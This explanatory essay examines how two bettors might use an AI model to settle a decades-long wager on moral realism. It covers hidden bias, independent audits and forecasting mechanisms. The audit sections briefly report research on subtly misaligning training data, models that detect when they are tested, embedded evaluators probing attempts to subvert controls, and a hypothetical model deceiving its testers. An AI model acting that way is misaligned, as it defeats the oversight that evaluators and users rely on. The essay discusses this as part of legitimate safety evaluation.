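Screening an AI resolver's training data can't prove that the resolver has no hidden bias. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The experiments used a small research model, so they don't establish how often this happens to large ones. Safety screens look for dangerous content, and an opinion about metaethics isn't dangerous, so Ben should expect even less protection from them.

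Keeping the exact prompt secret until the developer has released the model would stop anyone from training it on that wording. A panel of models from rival companies would also help if only one company had introduced the bias.

Auditors also lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training only taught the models to do well on them. A public test of fairness for AI resolvers would probably have the same problem once developers began competing on it.

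### Who could do the audit?

Anyone can send questions to a released model, but only the developer can show an auditor the training data, earlier versions and its own test results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside the companies, partly because models detect when they are being tested and some of the worst risks arise before release. Ava and Ben care less about risks before release, but they would benefit from an auditor who had seen how the developer trained the model they rely on.

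#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

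METR freely shares its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions and list which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

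By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to give Anthropic a veto over publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they probably had much less to reveal. Deeper access gives an auditor better grounds for a conclusion, but may leave readers less able to check it.

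#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

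Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

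Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction on Apollo. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

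#### What a party to a contract would need

| What Ava and Ben need | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate on questions like theirs | Studies risks from Anthropic's models and research | Study subversion, deception and monitoring |
| Evidence that both of them can read | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions |
| A report on the exact model in their contract | Covers only Anthropic's models | Cover only OpenAI's models, and Transluce can't publish on internal ones |
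| An auditor they both chose | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the groups and approves Transluce's staff |

These programmes look for dangers to the public, so they don't measure fairness between two parties to a contract. Their findings could still rule out a model as a resolver. If METR reported that a model had deceived its testers, for example, Ben would be foolish to accept it. A favourable report would help him much less, because a model can be safe to release and still be a poor judge of metaethics.

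The redactions would also matter more to Ben than to most readers, because he needs to know whether an auditor's evidence covers his kind of question, and the missing pages may contain that information. A government deciding whether to worry about a model can act on METR's overall conclusion.

The selection rule in Ava and Ben's model clause would today select Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes from neither company. Because its weights are open, they could hire an auditor without permission from its developer, Moonshot, and let both sides read everything she found. They should split her fee equally, have each side write half the questions, and forbid her to bet on the result. She should also test the model with the same prompt, software and settings that the notary will use. The software around a model can change how well it performs, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging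 Face, as reported by EconoTimes.

Open weights don't reveal the training data, so this auditor would know less than METR about how training produced the model's views. If Ava and Ben use a closed model, they could adopt part of Transluce's arrangement and have someone independent of the developer read the unredacted audit. That reader would tell them whether the redacted evidence bears on their question and whether it supports the audit's conclusion. OpenAI's board committee couldn't do this, because it answers to the foundation that oversees the developer.

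## What if the verdict is decades away?

Ava and Ben's model clause sets the verdict for September 2032, but nobody knows whether a model fit to judge moral realism will exist by then. If they choose a date 20 or 30 years away, the wait matters little to them, since neither signed in the hope of a quick profit. It is a much bigger problem for a market, because traders could earn money elsewhere in the meantime. That affects Ava and Ben too, because Ava needs a large market if she wants more than about a twofold gain, and both would like to use a market price to check whether 10 percent is a sensible estimate.

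### Forecasts that wait for AGI

Ozzie Gooen suggested that forecasting markets and tournaments leave the evaluation of forecasts until after AGI. Checking answers is one of the main costs of running them, and he expected AGI to do it more cheaply and perhaps far more accurately. People would state their probabilities now, and the organisers would settle the questions soon after AGI arrived, perhaps only if it arrived within 30 years. Gooen thought there was at least a 20 percent chance that legal contracts would still hold for a meaningful time afterwards. He thought the most important question was whether the prospect of a good evaluation would make forecasters careful today.

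One critic replied that if a question has a probability p of never resolving, the effect is roughly a tax of p on the reward for good work. If a week of research would earn a forecaster $1,000 once the question resolved, but there is an 80 percent chance that it never will, she can expect only $200. She also gets no feedback for years, so she can't learn from her mistakes and the organisers can't find out who forecasts well.

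Gooen answered that the reason for the failure matters. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies next week, and a $50 investment pays $70 the week after. The average payout is only $35, but if people survive, they have $70 instead of $50, and if they die, they have no use for the money either way. This is a good reply for money that people would have saved anyway, but not for the week of research, which the forecaster could have spent on something she enjoyed. The chance of failure therefore mainly discourages effort, which a market needs for its prices to be informative.

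Money might also lose its value if people survive. One commenter suggested that everyone might live in paradise whatever they owned, or that the economy might grow so much that a tiny sum would buy luxury for ages. Gooen expected that many people would still care how large a share of resources they held, and pointed out that only some people with money need to care. Ava does, because she wants to use resources to do good rather than to live on them.

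Gooen gave the idea a 2 percent chance of looking useful in ten years. The critic gave a prize scheme of this kind less than a 4 percent chance of adding more than $1 million of value compared with just paying smart people to do their best.

Forecasters would also have to predict the conclusions of something smarter than themselves. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a modest precedent, an experiment that used forecasters on an online platform to extend one evaluator's research into claims about the industrial revolution. But those forecasters were predicting the conclusions of a person who thought much as they did.

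### What waiting costs

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the verdict is yes, and a trader can buy it for 50 cents when she thinks it is worth 60. She expects to gain 20 percent, which is excellent if the verdict comes next year. The table shows what happens if the verdict comes later. The last column assumes she could safely earn 4 percent a year elsewhere.

| Years until the verdict | Her expected return per year | Return per year if yes were certain | Most she should pay |
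|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 58 cents |
| 5 | 3.7% | 15% | 49 cents |
| 20 | 0.9% | 3.5% | 27 cents |
| 30 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 18 cents |

If the verdict is 20 years away, even a trader certain of yes wouldn't buy at 50 cents, because doubling her money over that time earns less than 4 percent a year. So the price could stay at 50 cents no matter what traders knew.

As a partial fix, Gooen suggested letting people stake shares instead of cash. If both sides put index funds into escrow, the pot grows during the wait and the winner takes all of it. The trader no longer gives up an ordinary return, so her 20 percent edge is a real gain, though a small one for 20 years. If she values every doubling of her wealth equally, her best stake is a fifth of what she owns, and the bet is then worth about as much to her as a certain gain of 2 percent. On savings of $100,000, that is $2,000, too little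 to pay for much research into metaethics.

### A chain of yearly markets

Another commenter proposed replacing the long market with a chain of one-year contracts, so that nobody's money would be tied up for more than a year. Each contract would pay the price of the following year's contract, except the last, which would pay according to the verdict.

However, the prices can agree with each other and all be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 60 cents but every market in the chain trades at 30. A trader who buys this year at 30 receives next year's price, which is also 30, and earns nothing for being right. She profits only if she keeps buying until the chain ends, so she has to wait as long as she would have in a single market.

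The commenter who proposed the chain replied that she needn't wait if the error shrinks gradually. If the price rises from 10 cents to 20 in a year, an early buyer doubles her money. But she has to expect next year's traders to correct the price, and they will do so only if they expect the same of the traders after them. If everyone knew that the chain ended in 2046, the last traders would have a good reason to push the price to 60, the traders before them could anticipate this, and so on back to the present. With AGI, nobody knows which link is the last. If the verdict has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and the price otherwise stays the same, buying at 50 cents what is worth 60 earns an expected 1 percent a year, so the chain barely improves on the single market.

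### Paying forecasters before the truth is known

Other schemes pay people without waiting for the verdict. They differ in whether anyone ever has to see the truth.

| Method | What decides the payment | Does anyone have to see the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Random evaluation | A thorough investigation of a few questions drawn by lot | Yes, for those questions |
| Reciprocal scoring | The typical forecast of another team | No |
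| Self-resolving market | The last forecast before the market closes | No |
| Evidence market | A lottery weighted by the evidence people submit | No, unless the market waits for an outside event |

There is little evidence that such schemes work in practice. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, and couldn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that participants don't understand what they are being paid for. In one experiment on philosophical questions, telling people that truthful answers would score better changed their responses to four of seven questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. Lehmann also points out that most of these methods assume everyone has imperfect information about the same truth, which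 may not be the case for philosophical opinions.

#### Investigating a random few

The economist Robin Hanson proposes investigating a few randomly chosen questions very thoroughly and leaving the rest alone. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and each would cost $10,000 to investigate properly. Investigating all of them would cost $10 million, but investigating 20, drawn at random after the forecasts are in, would cost $200,000. If the organisers multiply the payments on those 20 by 50, each forecaster's average reward stays the same. As Lehmann explains, if honest forecasts earn the most on average under a scoring rule, they still do when the rule has only a small chance of being applied.

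This reduces the cost of checking but can't replace checking, because somebody must still find the truth about the 20. No amount of money would make that possible for moral realism. But a sponsor could use the method to predict a resolver's answers. She could collect forecasts of how a panel of philosophers would answer 1,000 questions after a month's study, then convene the panel for only 20 of them. The prices would be forecasts of the panel's opinion, which Ava and Ben could treat as a rough guide to a model's.

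#### Predicting the other team

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes reciprocal scoring as a way to avoid waiting a century for an answer. The organiser splits good forecasters into teams and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters may instead expect the others to be lazy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could win by all saying zero. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, the other two can win only by doing it too.

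A forecaster also has a reason to ignore anything that only she knows. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5 percent. That works for articles, but nobody else is likely to find a new argument about moral realism. The method would therefore be slowest to reward the kind of insight that might settle the question.

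The main experiment had 1,284 participants, who forecast ten short-term outcomes such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 prizes for being closest to the real outcome, another for being closest to a panel of "superforecasters" with excellent records, and a third by chance. On a scale where lower scores mean smaller errors, the median was −0.53 for people scored on the outcome, −0.52 for those scored on the panel and −0.34 for those with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than outcome scoring, at −0.51 against −0.61.

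These are good results, but Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting what experts would say, not what people like themselves would say. They had every reason to think the experts accurate, and the experts were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. In another experiment he reviews, people whose pay depended on each other's reports soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people on a flat fee were more honest.

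Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but that doesn't show that either team was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments didn't adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range risks, but says the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

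#### Letting the last forecast decide

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that needs no outcome at all. People give their probabilities one at a time, and each person sees every earlier forecast. After each forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. Everyone except the last few is then paid for moving the forecast towards the final one, by the formula

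r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

where q is the person's own forecast, q′ is the one before it and r is the final one. Suppose Ava raises the forecast from 50 to 60 percent and the organiser pays $100 for each point of this score. If the final forecast is 70 percent, she gains about $6. If it is 40 percent, she loses about $6.

The last forecaster has seen everything that came before, so her estimate should be the best available substitute for the truth. Ava might exaggerate to mislead her, but if enough people with independent evidence come in between, their forecasts outweigh the exaggeration. People near the end have too few successors for this to work, so they get a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that under these rules, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody moves the forecast, so nobody earns anything, which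 makes that kind of collusion unattractive. Participants could also collude by all swapping the meanings of yes and no, though this seems unlikely in practice.

The proof assumes that participants begin with the same estimate and that their evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. Neither assumption is plausible for moral realism. Philosophers start with very different estimates, and their evidence overlaps because they read the same books. AI models also learn from much the same text. If the earlier forecasters all rely on one flawed argument, the last will probably rely on it too, and the market will pay the others for having moved towards her mistake.

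Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, and Lehmann describes two on simpler self-resolving markets, which settle at their own final price. In one, people used play money to predict the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed any difference between the two markets. In the other experiment, with only 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they were no better than guessing.

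A self-resolving market can also come about by accident. Researchers once ran a market on which psychology experiments other laboratories would replicate. The replications took much longer than expected, so the researchers paid everyone at the final prices, and none of the psychologists objected. The prices had been right about 75 percent of the time. But the traders had expected a real outcome, so this is no evidence that a market works when people know from the start that there won't be one.

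#### Paying for evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) describe a market that pays people for submitting evidence as well as for forecasting. Two of them work at Gensyn, the company behind Delphi. In an example from Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves*, people bet on which of two AI models is better at reviewing a certain kind of contract clause. A lawyer submits a clause that one model misreads and the other gets right. She is paid without placing a bet, so she can contribute even if she dislikes risk. The reward is largest when the market is most uncertain, so the same improvement in the evidence earns about 3.5 times as much when the price is at 50 percent as when it is at 95.

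The market can settle once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence. It draws the winner by lottery because, if the answer with the most support always won, someone with a lot of evidence could hold back the pieces that hurt her bet. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the evidence affects the odds. Suppose 70 of 100 pieces support yes and 30 support no. At a temperature of 0.1, yes wins 98 percent of the time, but the proof puts no useful limit on what a trader with ten pieces could gain by withholding them. At a temperature of 1, withholding them can shift the chance of yes by at most 5 percentage points, but yes wins only 60 percent of the time.

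Gensyn admits the tension but replies that the lottery only distributes the money, and anyone who wants the answer can read it directly from the evidence. That is fine for a company choosing software. But distributing the money is the whole purpose of Ava and Ben's deal, and a draw that goes against the better-supported answer 40 percent of the time would ruin it.

Counting evidence also suits some questions much better than others. It is easier to check whether a model misread a clause than whether an argument for moral realism succeeds. Hossain and colleagues propose having an AI judge verify submissions and requiring a stake from anyone who disputes its decision, so the parties would still need an AI resolver they trusted. Ava and Ben could still use the payments, without the lottery, to attract good arguments for their evidence file before it closes.

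### A real bet with a distant date

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed on a bet about whether AI will cause explosive growth, on terms given in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak by the end of 2033. They have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so each side breaks even on average if the chance of explosive growth is 20 percent.

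The "previous peak" is the highest figure for any quarter at least a year before the one being measured. Under this definition, merely recovering from a recession does not count as explosive growth. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 88 and then returned to 102 within a year, it would have grown by 16 percent but be only 2 percent above its peak. The terms also specify the exact government data series and define the population as human beings only, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.

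Growth figures change as statisticians collect more data, so the parties had to decide which version counts. In most cases, the first release to show a result settles the bet. If a release puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties use the third official estimate for that quarter instead. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. These rules slightly favour the fast-growth side, because a mistaken figure of 15.6 percent would end the bet at once, while a later release could still correct a mistaken 14.4.

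Ava and Ben should be careful with the rule that any qualifying quarter is enough. If they asked a model about moral realism every year for 20 years and Ava won on the first yes, a model with a 2 percent chance of a false yes each year would have a 33 percent chance of giving at least one. Asking on a single date would keep the risk at 2 percent. The other parts of the bet adapt well.

| Problem | A term Ava and Ben could use |
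|---|---|
| The result is close to the line | If 16 or 17 of the 20 runs agree, the notary runs 40 more with seeds listed in advance, and 36 must agree |
| Opinion changes later | Once the deal has settled, a different answer from a newer model doesn't reopen it |
| A word acquires a new meaning | The definitions attached at signing apply, whatever the words mean by then |
| The source disappears | A named arbiter chooses the nearest replacement |

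The extra runs are worth having because a model that answers yes on 90 percent of seeds would give 16 or 17 yes answers out of 20 about 28 percent of the time, and the original clause would then return the stakes.

The bet's weakest term is the one on settling disputes. A neutral arbiter will decide any dispute, for example if the government stops publishing the series, but the parties haven't chosen one or said how they will. By the time they need an arbiter, each side will know which candidates are likely to favour it, and whoever is losing will have a reason to refuse them all. Ava and Ben should name theirs at signing, along with a successor and an institution that will appoint someone if both the arbiter and the successor have died.

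The parties have put nothing in escrow and rely on each other's honour and reputation. If Moll and Ho had locked $240,000 in an account that paid no interest, they would have given up about $82,000 in returns by early 2034, assuming 4 percent a year. That is more than the $60,000 they could win, even after the bet's adjustment for ordinary inflation. Public figures who know each other's work can reasonably skip escrow to avoid this cost, but strangers in a market can't.

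### What has to survive the wait

Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox made a long-term bet, which Fox describes in *Bets on an Extreme Future*. Hanson wins if the first general AI to control more computing power than human brains comes mostly from copying those brains, and Fox wins if it doesn't. Fox worries that by then the bettors might be extinct, copied thousands of times, or merged with other minds.

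A more likely problem is that Ava or Ben dies before the verdict. A promise backed only by reputation is weak once the person who made it is dead, because Ben's heirs may not care what Ava's friends think of them. The contract should bind both estates and keep the stakes in escrow. Ava could also have her winnings paid to a charity, as MacAskill will if he wins the growth bet, because she wants the money to do good and the charity may outlive her.

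The stake has to keep its value too. The growth bet adjusts its payments for consumer prices, so they keep their purchasing power. Hanson and Fox agreed that the loser would pay whatever $3,000 invested in a broad stock fund had become. That suits Ava better, because she cares about her share of the world's resources. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year for ten years, a stake that only kept up with prices would shrink to about 7 percent of its original share of the economy. A stock fund would probably do much better, though it could miss most of the gains if they went to private companies or governments.

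Over 30 years, the model is the easiest part to lose. If Ava and Ben had committed to a model that exists today, they would need to store its weights, its software, and chips that could still run it. A rule for picking a future model avoids this, but it works only if somebody still publishes the index it names, so their arbiter should have the power to choose another index.

Finally, the words have to keep their meaning until the verdict. Hanson and Fox dealt with this by describing two extremes: a copy of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain, and the general algorithms that appeared in AI journals when they made the bet. The judge only has to decide which extreme the real AI is closer to. Ava and Ben could attach two short essays, one stating the kind of moral realism that would make Ava want the money and one stating the view that would not. A future reader who no longer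 used the term "moral realism" could still say which essay the model's conclusion resembled.

Hanson and Fox's bet is void if its terms make little sense when the time comes, though they intend to tolerate modest ambiguity. Ava and Ben need a similar clause, but the arbiter should apply it before anyone runs the model, so that the loser can't use it to get out of the agreement.
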